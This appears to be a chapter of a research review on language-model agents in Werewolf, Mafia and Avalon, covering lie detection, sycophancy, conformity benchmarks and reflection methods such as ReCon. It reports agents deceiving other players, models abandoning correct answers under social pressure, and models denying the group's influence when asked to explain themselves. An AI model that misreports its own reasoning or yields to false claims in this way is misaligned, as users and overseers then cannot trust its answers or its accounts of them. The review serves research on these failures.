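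An agent that can't work out a player's motives might still notice that the player sounds dishonest. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) tested this in *Hidden in Plain Text* using Mafia, the game Werewolf is based on. They gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of 35 games between GPT-4o agents and 28 games between people, cut off after different numbers of days, and asked it to name the two mafia members.

| Result | GPT-4o games | Guessing | Human games | Guessing |
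|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one (%) | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.6 | 40.3 |
| Named both (%) | 8.1 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

The detector named at least one mafia member in 31 per cent of cases after one day of a GPT-4o game, which is no better than guessing, and in 69 per cent after three days. Part of this rise probably came from elimination, since the mafia kill only innocent players at night and the detector could see who had died. But with two such deaths and eight candidates left, guessing would succeed only 46 per cent of the time, so the detector was also getting information from the talk or the votes.

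The agent sometimes reasoned poorly. In one game, it named Elliot and River as mafia partners, although it had noted that Elliot accused River and voted against him. It didn't explain why a partner would do this, though mafia members sometimes turn on each other for cover. Of the two, only River was in the mafia.

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do, because the detector did worse on the models' games. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The transcripts were also very different: the GPT-4o games averaged 269 messages of 110 words, and the human games averaged 73 messages of six words.

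*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on single messages from Werewolf games in Chinese. It used only messages from ordinary werewolves and villagers, because players with special roles have different things to talk about. Five models each judged 480 messages, half of them from werewolves, after seeing two labelled examples from each side. They were right 60.8 to 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

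Suppose a judge is right 65 per cent of the time about werewolves and villagers alike. Its verdict is weak evidence about any one player. If it calls Player 2 a werewolf, the odds that Player 2 is one are multiplied by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. A villager in a seven-player game who thought there was a one in three chance of this should now put it at 48 per cent.

Werewolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than villagers did, so distrusting only confident speakers, or only hesitant ones, wouldn't work well. They also used more emotionally intense language, but this difference came almost entirely from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence".

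A judge can identify a werewolf without detecting a lie. Cui and colleagues didn't check which messages were false, and werewolves often tell the truth and villagers make mistakes. In a separate test, a simple text classifier distinguished village players with special roles from ordinary villagers with about 90 per cent accuracy, even though both groups are on the same side. Such classifiers may rely mainly on what each role tends to talk about.

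### Whether written reasoning helps

If agents skip steps, asking them to write out their reasoning might help. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects sycophancy in six models, using about 3,000 questions with a correct answer and about 3,000 without one, such as moral dilemmas. Each model first answered without a hint, then answered the same question again after the user or a Stanford professor suggested a different answer. If the question had a correct answer, the suggestion was always wrong. The models answered either directly or with a chain of thought.

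The table shows how often, in per cent, models gave up a correct answer for the suggested one.

| Model | User, direct | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
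| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the models, sometimes by more than half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in more often when it reasoned, and about twice as often when the suggestion came from a user. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, models were more likely to adopt the suggestion if their first answer had been wrong, which suggests they were less sure of those answers. Sycophancy was higher on questions without a correct answer. A villager with little evidence is in a similar position, so it may remain more sycophantic even when it reasons.

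Feng and colleagues also examined the three smallest models' reasoning in responses that ended with the suggested answer. On questions with a correct answer, the most common problem was inconsistent reasoning, which supported another answer, or none, before abruptly switching to the suggested one. Other responses contained faulty calculations or invented facts. On questions without a correct answer, the models usually listed only the advantages of the suggested option.

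The paper describes this as reasoning that masks sycophancy, but some of it may have been ordinary error. The researchers selected responses that ended in the suggested answer, so any mistakes in them would lead to that answer. To tell sycophancy from error, they would need to know how often the models make the same mistakes when nobody suggests an answer.

The opposite cases are also hard to interpret from the text. When a model accepted a suggestion in a direct answer but rejected it after reasoning, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. The model's internal states, however, favoured the suggested answer at first and moved away from it as the reasoning went on. In responses that ended in the suggested answer, the internal states came to favour it more strongly. Batra and colleagues found that many agents had apparently settled on a peer's answer before they wrote anything. Feng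 and colleagues' results suggest that writing can still reverse or reinforce such a decision.

If a villager goes along with a false accusation and repeats plausible reasons for it aloud, those reasons can also mislead the other players by making the accusation look better supported.

### Are stronger models still misled?

Recent frontier models do much better than chance at finding hidden players, but they still make many mistakes. Saad and colleagues gave several models 25 of their Avalon games and checked whether each model had named only the two evil players by the end.

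| Model | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Guessing | about 4 |

With so few games, even the gap between Claude and DeepSeek could be due to chance. Missing evidence probably doesn't explain all the failures, because GPT-5.4 wrote the reference answers without seeing the roles and was right in 23 of the 25 games. That figure is inflated, though, because GPT-5.4 made two attempts at each answer, and when both met the quality criteria, a judge who knew the roles chose the one closer to the truth.

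The games may also be easier than real ones. Software set the votes and mission results, language models wrote the dialogue to fit assigned tactics, and some evil players were deliberately clumsy. A small model, Qwen3-8B, solved 18 of the 25 games after training on similar ones. In 20 games between people, it named both evil players only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent before training and 10 per cent for guessing.

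In Werewolf games that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran with models available in February 2026, ability varied by role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash raised their team's chances of winning in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse than average as the seer, which the researchers attribute to difficulty sharing private information without attracting suspicion. The listeners may be partly responsible, because a seer also fails when the village rejects a true claim.

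Stronger models may be easiest to fool once they trust a liar, since the six closed models that Yang and colleagues tested still followed werewolves they trusted.

Agents can get better at a game without judging claims more independently. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, rewarding it only for winning. The share of the majority side's votes that went to a hidden opponent rose from 41 to 82 per cent, and the agents checked each other's claims against public evidence more often. But the trained villagers also learned to repeat their seer's words exactly, which works well when the seer is genuine. In a game the model had not trained on, players copied an accusation in the same way and voted out an innocent player.

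## Reflection before speaking and voting

The 2023 report on susceptibility recommended reflection as a remedy but didn't test it. At about the same time, two other groups built agents that reflected before acting, one for Werewolf and one for Avalon. The models they used are now long out of date, and their results show more about how well the agents played than about whom they believed. Later experiments with reasoning and exam questions show more clearly when reconsidering an answer helps.

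### Seven questions before a Werewolf turn

Xu and colleagues needed to fit a long game into GPT-3.5's short prompt, and they hoped their procedure for doing so would also improve its reasoning. Before each action, an agent went through six steps.

1. The software collected the 15 latest messages and some older ones that its rules rated as important.
2. The model chose five questions from a list of nine for its role and made up two more. A villager, for example, could ask who had claimed to be the seer and whether to trust them.
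3. For each question, a search program found the closest matches among everything the agent had seen or written, and the model answered in at most two sentences.
4. The model turned the messages and answers into a short reflection on the state of the game.
5. The software looked up similar reflections from earlier games, and the model drew one sentence of advice from what those players had done.
6. The model reasoned step by step and then spoke or acted.

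In the third step, the prompt presented the retrieved messages as "possible answers" and told the model to reply "without any analysis". This weakness matters for susceptibility because, if a villager asked who was most likely to be a werewolf, the possible answers could include a werewolf's accusation. Du and Zhang's later software at least sorted statements by how reliable the agent considered each speaker.

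Xu and colleagues print one complete turn, in which Player 2 is the witch. The agent suspects Player 1 of steering the conversation away from roles, but decides twice that it doesn't know enough to use its poison. In its reflection, it plans to gather more information before concluding anything. The only advice it gets from earlier games is to use its drugs wisely. The agent then repeats that there is not enough evidence against anyone, but votes to kill Player 1. The moderator had asked whom it wanted to protect, and elsewhere in the paper Xu and colleagues give this kind of reply as an example of hallucination.

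Xu and colleagues also ran the turn with parts of the procedure removed. Without the reflection and the advice, the agent poisoned Player 4, who had voted against it, even though it noted that other players might have influenced Player 4. Without the step-by-step reasoning, it decided to save the poison until it had better evidence. They consider this last choice weaker, but it is the only one of the three that follows from the agent's own answers. They don't reveal Player 1's role, so we can't tell which choice was best.

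To test each component, they took 50 outputs from the full system and from each reduced version, and had a person judge whether the outputs were reasonable. The full system did best, but a reasonable message can still rest on a false belief, so this test doesn't show whether reflection reduces false beliefs. The win rates don't show this either, because those experiments varied the advice from earlier games and not the reflection. The village generally won more often with advice, most clearly when it came from 10 or 20 earlier games, but more experience did not steadily improve the results.

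Xu and colleagues also report that agents trusted each other based on evidence instead of following blindly. However, they did not count a bare "I agree" as trust, so their measure leaves out one of the clearest signs of blind following. In their sample game, Player 7, a villager, repeated two whole sentences from the previous speaker, a werewolf. This did no harm because the sentences only urged caution and further discussion, but reflection had apparently not stopped the villager from repeating the last thing it read.

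### ReCon's five steps

The Avalon method is called Recursive Contemplation, or ReCon. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe it in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* with five equations, each specifying the model's inputs and output.

Suppose an agent is Merlin in a six-player game, and the leader has proposed a team that includes Morgana. In a similar position, an agent using an ordinary chain of thought announced that it was Merlin, which reveals to the assassin whom to name at the end of the game. With ReCon, the turn might go as follows (the thoughts and speeches are invented).

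1. From the discussion, its private information and its previous guesses, the agent makes a new guess at the other players' roles. Merlin already knows who is evil and guesses that Player 4 is Percival.
2. From the discussion, its private information, the new guesses and its instructions, the agent writes a private thought. Merlin wants to keep Morgana off the team without revealing how it knows about her.
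3. From all of this, the agent drafts a speech. Merlin's draft is "Player 3 is evil, so I reject this team."
4. From the draft, the discussion and its private information, the agent works out how players in each role would hear the speech. Merlin realizes that the assassin would wonder how anyone could be so certain this early.
5. The agent uses this analysis to revise both the thought and the speech. Merlin now says that it would prefer a team with someone who has explained their reasoning more fully.

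The software adds only the revised speech to the public log.

An agent might catch a lie while it guesses roles or writes its private thought. The role-guessing prompt includes instructions to consider past missions, to mark each guess as certain or unknown, and not to rely solely on earlier guesses. The prompt for imagining other players' reactions is for checking whether the draft gives away the agent's role, so an agent could do this part perfectly and still believe a werewolf or an assassin.

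In one of the paper's examples, a ReCon agent resists a false claim. Players 1 and 2 had gone on a failed mission, and Player 2 had then joined a successful one. Player 1, who was evil, claimed to be loyal and suggested that a teammate had caused the failure. A loyal servant replied that the group should be wary of Player 1, but also called Players 2 and 6 "proven reliable".

The caution was justified, but the praise went too far. Suppose the servant was the third member of the successful team and evil players sabotage a mission half the time. Two of the other five players are evil, so each starts with a 40 per cent chance of being evil. After the two missions, the chance is 72 per cent for Player 1, 44 per cent for Player 2 and 17 per cent for Player 6. Player 2's successful mission does not fully offset the failed one. If evil players sabotage 80 per cent of the time, Player 2's chance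 falls to 24 per cent, which is reassuring but does not prove that Player 2 is good.

### What ReCon's win rates measure

GPT-3.5 wrote the first drafts of ReCon's thoughts and speeches, and GPT-4 revised them. The ordinary agents used GPT-3.5 with chain of thought, except in one comparison where the good side used GPT-4.

| Good side | Evil side | Games won by the good side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 15.0 |
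| Chain of thought, GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 40.0 |
| ReCon | Chain of thought | 83.3 |
| ReCon | ReCon | 19.4 |

The 83.3 per cent figure therefore comes from games in which only the good side had ReCon. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't state the number of games behind these rates, but the percentages fit samples of about 20 (83.3 per cent is 15 out of 18, and 15.0 per cent is 3 out of 20). Even if the samples were that small, the gap between 40.0 and 83.3 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, so GPT-4 alone doesn't explain ReCon's success. But part of the gain may have come from giving the model several attempts per turn, regardless of how it used them.

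Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the evil side used ReCon too. An evil player can use the method to plan a lie, imagine how it will sound and improve it. The result against weaker opponents is therefore a poor guide to how well a villager who reflects would cope with a werewolf who does the same.

Wang, Liu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. They argue that ReCon helps honest players more than deceivers, because the evil side won 85.0 per cent of games when neither side had it and 70.6 per cent when both did. But the reported win rates with ReCon on both sides, 19.4 per cent for good and 70.6 per cent for evil, add up to only 90. Some games may have ended without a winner, or one of the figures may be a misprint. Giving both sides ReCon raised the good side's win rate by about 14 points if it won 29.4 per cent of those games, but by only about 4 if it won 19.4 per cent.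 With about 20 games per setting, either difference could be chance.

Even a reliable rise in wins wouldn't show that the good players had become better at judging what they heard, because a Merlin who hid their identity better would win more games with loyal servants who were just as gullible as before.

In a separate comparison, ChatGPT agents played 20 games, and GPT-4 compared the responses that different methods produced to the same prompts. It preferred ReCon to the plain chain of thought on all six criteria, including logic and concealment. In one printed pair, Percival comments on a proposed team that consists of the assassin and Morgana. With the plain chain of thought, Percival supports the team and agrees to include an evil player "for balance", the same bad argument that misled a loyal servant in another game. With ReCon, Percival suggests adding other players but still calls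 the assassin's inclusion fair. GPT-4 judged the plain response more persuasive in this pair, partly because it agreed with the consensus.

### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested reflection against peer pressure on questions with known answers. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks. One task, for example, is to work out where objects end up after several swaps, much like the seer's problem in the 2023 report. The model under test answers each question in five situations, which the researchers call protocols:

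- In Raw, it answers alone.
- In Correct Guidance, six other agents first give the correct answer.
- In Wrong Guidance, the six agents first give the same wrong answer.
- In Trust, the six agents are right in five earlier discussions and then wrong about the current question.
- In Doubt, they are wrong in five earlier discussions and then right.

Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were correct, so it has to judge the others' record for itself.

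For the last three protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly alone but wrongly after seeing the other answers. For Correct Guidance, it is the share of originally wrong answers that became right. The researchers tested eleven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, and three sizes of Llama 3.1. The table gives the rates for nine of them as percentages.

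| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1 | 54.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |

In the Doubt protocol the other agents are right, so a model that changes from right to wrong has gone against them, and "conformity" is a misleading name for the result. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 91.2 per cent of the questions it could answer correctly alone. It had apparently learned from the earlier discussions to reject whatever the group said. In Werewolf, a villager like this might reject a true accusation because the accuser had been wrong the day before.

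Some of the other changes were probably random. Under Wrong Guidance, Llama 3 70B lost 14.7 per cent of its correct answers, yet its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 percentage points, so it must also have corrected some of its own mistakes. Those corrections can't be conformity, because six agents were all recommending a wrong answer. Asking the model the same questions a second time without the other agents would have shown how often its answers change anyway.

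Llama 3 70B conformed more often after more earlier discussions and when more agents agreed with each other. Under Trust, its conformity rate was 33.9 per cent after one earlier discussion and 44.4 per cent after five. Under Doubt, the rate was 69.9 per cent when all six agents agreed and 32.6 per cent when only three did.

Under Trust, however, Qwen2 72B's conformity rate rose from about 30 to 39.9 per cent when one of the six agents disagreed with the others and gave the correct answer. Weng and colleagues suggest that a single dissenter may increase conformity. But this dissenter had given wrong answers in all the earlier discussions, while the other five agents had been right, so the model had good reason to discount it. The contrast may also have made the majority look even more reliable.

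### Asking a model to double-check

The researchers then tried two remedies on Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. The first replaced the usual instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", with personas that encouraged independent thinking. The second added a message asking the model to double-check its answer.

The independence rate is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct under both Trust and Doubt. The personas raised it from 28.6 to 40.0 per cent for Llama and from 57.6 to 68.6 per cent for Qwen.

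Reflection helped Llama much more than Qwen. It raised Llama's independence rate to 68.5 per cent and cut its conformity rate from 44.4 to 22.8 per cent under Trust and from 69.9 to 35.2 per cent under Doubt. Qwen's conformity rate rose from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent under Trust, although Qwen improved under the other protocols designed to mislead it. Qwen's independence rate hardly changed.

According to Weng and colleagues, Qwen tended to abandon its original answer and side with the majority when it reflected. This may be reasonable, since agreement among six agents who have just been right five times is good evidence. A model that thinks harder about their record may follow them for that reason. In Werewolf, asking a villager to reflect on a seer's record could therefore help a malevolent seer like those in Fauchard and colleagues' experiment.

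The request to double-check also gave the models room to reason before their final answer. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought might work as well. Without a comparison of the two, we can't tell whether Llama benefited from reviewing an answer it had already given or just from having more room to reason.

The personas lowered conformity under Correct Guidance in both models, and reflection lowered it in Qwen, so the models accepted fewer correct answers from others. A villager that used these methods to resist false claims would also ignore more true warnings.

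### Defending the first answer

A model asked to reflect may justify its answer instead of reconsidering it. Weng and colleagues looked for this in 514 cases in which Llama 3 70B or Qwen2 72B had changed its answer in a way they counted as conformity. They asked the model to explain its choice, assess the others' answers, and say what it would choose if asked again.

| Response | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2 72B |
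|---|---|---|
| Admitted the others' influence and changed its answer | 129 | 1 |
| Admitted the influence and kept its answer | 31 | 6 |
| Denied the influence and changed its answer | 22 | 31 |
| Denied the influence and kept its answer | 72 | 222 |

Qwen denied any influence and stood by its answer in 85 per cent of cases. Standing by the answer was sometimes right, because the sample included answers that the group had corrected. But a player that behaved this way after accepting a false accusation would keep its error and give reasons for it other than the group's influence.

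Llama's readiness to confess isn't clearly better. A question such as "Why did you choose this?" can sound like criticism, and models often back down when challenged. Llama may have recognized the group's influence, or it may have agreed with what the question seemed to imply. The researchers could test this by asking the same questions of a model that had answered correctly without pressure and counting how often it apologized and changed its answer.

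An agent's account of its reasoning is weak evidence of why it voted as it did, as with the chains of thought that Feng and colleagues examined.

### Reflecting on a misleading history

Reflection can also strengthen a false claim that is already in the record. Xu and colleagues' agents stored their reflections with the messages they had seen, so the search program could later return an agent's own suspicion as an answer to a new question.

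In the earlier example, one accusation tripled the villager's odds that Player 2 was a werewolf, bringing them to 3 to 2, or 60 per cent. The villager then writes in its reflection that Player 2 is suspicious. If it reads this note the next day and treats it as further evidence of the same strength, the odds become 9 to 2, or 82 per cent. If it does this again in the following round, they become 27 to 2, or 93 per cent. The villager has grown more confident, although nobody has said anything new, because it has counted the same accusation three times.

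As a simple safeguard, the agent could store each suspicion with its source, such as "Player 4 accused Player 2 on day one, without proof". It could then see that its note and the original accusation were the same piece of evidence.

Mistakes shared by the group are harder to catch. In Xu and colleagues' sample game, all five survivors on the village side eventually talked about a second werewolf who did not exist. An agent reviewing that discussion would find much agreement and few signs of the error. It would have done better to recount the werewolves from the moderator's announcements.

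### Reconsidering alone or in a group

If peers can spread errors, an agent might do better to reconsider its answer alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared reconsidering with and without peers. Each group consisted of ten copies of one model (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B). The agents answered maths problems with unusually large numbers and difficult exam questions on subjects such as physics and formal logic.

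Every agent answered once and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it saw its own previous answer and those of the nine others, with short explanations and each agent's stated confidence. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own. In a third condition, it saw explanations that other agents had written for unrelated problems, which tested whether any extra text would have the same effect. In every condition, the group's answer was the most common one after the second revision. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

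| Questions and model | One agent, no revision | Debate | Unrelated explanations | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Maths, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Maths, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Exams, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Exams, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Exams, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

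Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, though the differences for Llama were too small to be reliable. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because each agent read nine explanations in every round. On maths problems, Qwen used an average of 18,240 tokens per problem with debate and 5,396 with self-correction.

Ministral's collapse in maths, where the gap was 28 points, may partly reflect unfinished answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that long explanations from peers led Ministral to write so much that it reached its token limit before giving a valid answer. They raised the limit from 350 to 1,024 tokens for the exam questions but left it at 350 for maths. In the last round of maths debates, its agents wrote about 340 tokens each, so many probably hit the limit.

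Qwen's results are more informative. Voting among ten agents explains part of the improvement over a single agent, but not all of it. In the first round, at least one of the ten agents was right on only 39.7 per cent of the maths problems, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. After two rounds of working alone, the group scored 61.0 per cent, so revision must have produced correct answers that none of the agents had found at first. The original prompt asked for no more than four lines of work, which may have left many calculations unfinished or wrong.

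Debate also helped many individual Qwen agents. On maths, agents corrected wrong answers 18.8 per cent of the time and abandoned right ones 6.9 per cent of the time. But on the exam questions, the group was less accurate after debate than after self-correction, and more of Qwen's agents ended up with the most common answer (90.1 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent).

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested only small models without specialized roles and leave open whether models trained to reason at length would behave the same way. The larger obstacle to applying the result to Werewolf is that an exam question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a villager gets most of its evidence from the other players. A villager that ignored them would avoid their lies but also miss the seer's result, the contradictions between their stories and the way they voted.

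A villager could still separate its own judgement from the group's. For example, the software could prompt it for a private probability that each player is a werewolf, once before the discussion and again after each new claim. If a probability jumped, the agent would have to identify the message that justified the change. But recording a judgement can also make the agent stick to it, as Kumaran and colleagues found with questions about latitude, so this would help only if the agent's first impression was reasonably good.

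### When a second look can help

Reflection uses text that the agent already has. Information theory puts a limit on what this can achieve. If the roles influence the game's history, and the agent writes its reflection from that history alone, then

I(roles; reflection) ≤ I(roles; history)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The history includes the agent's private information. The model's general knowledge of how liars behave can help it interpret the history, but rereading the history doesn't add new facts about who holds which card in this game.

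Suppose two players each claim to be the seer and accuse the other, and no other evidence favours either of them. A villager should give each a 50 per cent chance of being genuine. If it is 90 per cent sure of one of them after reflecting, it has made a mistake, even if that player is the real seer.

Reflection should help most when the agent has good evidence but hasn't put it together. The seer in the 2023 report, who had to follow a single swapped card, was in this position. A villager who is about to vote for Player 5, despite having reasons that point to Player 2, could benefit from comparing the vote with those reasons. An agent that has accepted a false claim about the rules could benefit from checking it against the correct rules in its prompt.

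Reflection should help least when the relevant messages have dropped out of the prompt, when a summary has removed the speakers' names, or when a skilled liar has left no clues. In those cases, an agent needs new evidence, and reflection can only help it decide what to look for. A seer who can't choose between two rival stories could check the player whose role would disprove one of them. An ordinary villager can't check roles, but if two players claim to be the seer, it can ask both before the next night whom they will check and why, then compare their answers with what happens.

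## Dissent, retraining and the cost of resisting others

A villager that ignored everyone would never fall for a werewolf's lie, but it would also ignore the seer. The village's strongest plan in the Game Arena tests worked only because the other players believed the seer's announcement. Making agents harder to persuade can therefore do harm if they reject true claims as well as false ones.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a team game in which agents used part of a limited budget to check each other. The agent that never came to trust its teammates lost every scenario in which the team ran into trouble. A penalty for indecision caused 99 per cent of its deaths. Villagers in Werewolf have more reason to be wary, but they also have to agree on a target before the vote.

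### Resistance and receptivity

Resistance is how often an agent keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when its peers are right. Suppose each of four agents names a suspect in 100 games and is right in 60 of them before discussion. The other players then argue for an innocent player in those 60 games and for a real werewolf in the other 40.

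| Agent | Resistance (%) | Receptivity (%) | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its mind | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Always follows the group | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Leans towards its own view | 80 | 40 | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Can often tell who is right | 80 | 80 | 48 | 32 | 80 |

A test that used only wrong peers would rank the first agent highest and couldn't tell the last two apart. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, write the final column as a formula:

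accuracy after discussion = p × resistance + (1 − p) × receptivity

Here p is the share of answers that were right beforehand. In real games the group often agrees with the agent, so the differences would be smaller than in the table.

### Six remedies on one line

Hussain and Nielbo measured both rates for six remedies in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (August 2026). They tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then saw it again with one-line statements from four other assistants, who all gave the same answer. That answer was wrong if the model had been right, and right if it had been wrong.

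With no remedy, the group of wrong peers overturned 22.8 per cent of correct answers on general exam questions, 54.8 per cent on hard science questions and 71.0 per cent on short factual questions. On the exam questions, the rate ranged from 1.8 per cent for Yi-1.5-34B to 83.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Some of the overturned answers must have been lucky guesses, which a model has no reason to keep. Among correct answers that the model had kept against a single wrong peer, the rates fell to 14.7 per cent for the exam questions and 34.4 per cent for the science questions.

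The six remedies were:

- Devil's advocate, in which one of the four assistants gives a different wrong answer.
- Question distillation, an instruction to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers.
- An independent persona, which describes the model as a confident expert who doesn't defer to a majority.
- Reflection, an instruction to reconsider the question on its own merits.
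- Anchored reconsideration, an instruction to switch only for a specific reason.
- Reasoning first, an instruction to work through the question step by step before answering.

With the first five, the model had to answer immediately. "Reflection" here was one extra sentence in the prompt, and the model could not review anything in writing before answering. The table gives resistance and receptivity as percentages averaged over the 23 models.

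| Remedy | Exam, resistance | Exam, receptivity | Science, resistance | Science, receptivity | Facts, resistance | Facts, receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 59.6 | 41.1 | 70.0 | 17.8 | 94.3 |
| Devil's advocate | 76.4 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 66.3 | 17.9 | 93.3 |
| Question distillation | 80.0 | 53.8 | 44.9 | 64.6 | 19.6 | 93.7 |
| Independent persona | 79.4 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 59.2 | 23.2 | 87.9 |
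| Reflection | 82.8 | 44.3 | 49.4 | 54.0 | 27.8 | 86.3 |
| Anchored reconsideration | 79.8 | 48.9 | 45.7 | 58.8 | 22.9 | 88.7 |
| Reasoning first | 77.5 | 61.8 | 45.8 | 60.0 | 23.7 | 86.9 |

On a graph of resistance against receptivity, the first six rows lie close to a single downward-sloping line for each kind of question. Hussain and Nielbo call this line a frontier. They designed anchored reconsideration to avoid the trade-off between resistance and receptivity, but it failed to do so.

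The remedies differed, though, in how much receptivity was lost for each point of resistance gained. On exam questions, question distillation raised resistance by 5.1 points and lowered receptivity by 5.8, while reflection raised resistance by 7.9 and lowered receptivity by 15.3. The uncertainty on these figures is large, but a designer who wanted only a little more resistance would have some reason to prefer question distillation.

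Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the group is right. Suppose a villager's first suspicion is right a third of the time, as a random guess would be in a seven-player game with two werewolves. If reflection had the same effect in this game as on exam questions, it would help only if the group was nearly four times as likely to contradict a correct suspicion as to correct a wrong one. In the *SocialGym* games, most village votes went to a living werewolf, so a remedy with this tradeoff would probably have hurt the villagers.

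### Where reasoning helped

Reasoning first was the only remedy that raised both average resistance and average receptivity. It did so only on the exam questions, and neither gain was statistically reliable. Hussain and Nielbo then divided the 57 exam subjects into 20 whose answers can be worked out, such as physics and logic, and 37 that depend mostly on recall. In the first group, resistance rose from 70.7 to 77.9 per cent and receptivity from 62.9 to 72.5 per cent. Neither changed much in the second group. They made this division after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater who knew only the written criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

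The rise in receptivity may have little to do with the peers. The models gave their original answers without reasoning, and a model that reasons through a physics problem will correct some of its mistakes whether or not it sees other answers. Hussain and Nielbo did not test the models reasoning without peers, so they can't tell whether the models used their peers' answers better or solved the physics better. Either improvement would help a Werewolf agent. A villager could work out which cards moved, how many werewolves remain, or whether a player's story fits the public votes.

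The trade-off may also be weaker in a game. The assistants in this test used the same words, such as "The answer is A", whether they were right or wrong. Nothing in the conversation distinguished a good group from a bad one, so an instruction to be more sceptical could only apply to both. Werewolf players leave more evidence, including past votes, role claims and reasons to lie. An agent that used this evidence well could improve on both measures, but a general instruction to distrust others wouldn't show it how to use the evidence.

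### Peacemakers and troublemakers

A designer could make some agents tend to agree and others tend to object, instead of changing every agent in the same way. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested such mixes in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. Two or three agents, running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B, debated exam and common-sense questions for up to five rounds.

To measure sycophancy between agents, the researchers had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). They also counted how often an agent abandoned a correct answer during a disagreement. The two measures had a correlation of 0.902 across the common-sense debates. This is less informative than it sounds, because an agent that drops a correct answer usually adopts another agent's answer, which also counts as echoing.

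A third measure was how often the whole group failed to agree on the right answer, counting only questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. The rate on common-sense questions was 81.7 per cent for two Qwen agents and 43.4 per cent for three. These figures include debates that ended with the agents still disagreeing, so they overstate how often the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

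The researchers then wrote eight personas, from a troublemaker that readily disagrees to a peacemaker that puts harmony above accuracy, and tried every pairing. They conclude that the best groups combine the two types. The figures for pairs answering common-sense questions offer only weak support for this:

| Pair | No persona | Worst pairing | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 83.62 | 81.98 | 83.87 |
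| Qwen and Llama | 81.00 | 78.95 | 82.06 |

All figures are percentages of correct answers. On the 1,221 questions, the best Qwen pairing answered three more correctly than the pair without personas. Picking the best of 45 pairings after seeing the scores could easily produce a gain that small. The best Qwen and Llama pairing consisted of two troublemakers rather than a mix of personas. A single Qwen agent scored 85.50 per cent, higher than any pairing in the table.

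The evidence against uniformly agreeable groups is somewhat stronger. Two peacemakers gave the worst result for the Qwen pair, and the worst groups elsewhere were usually very agreeable too. Personas made a difference of up to 5.9 percentage points on exam questions.

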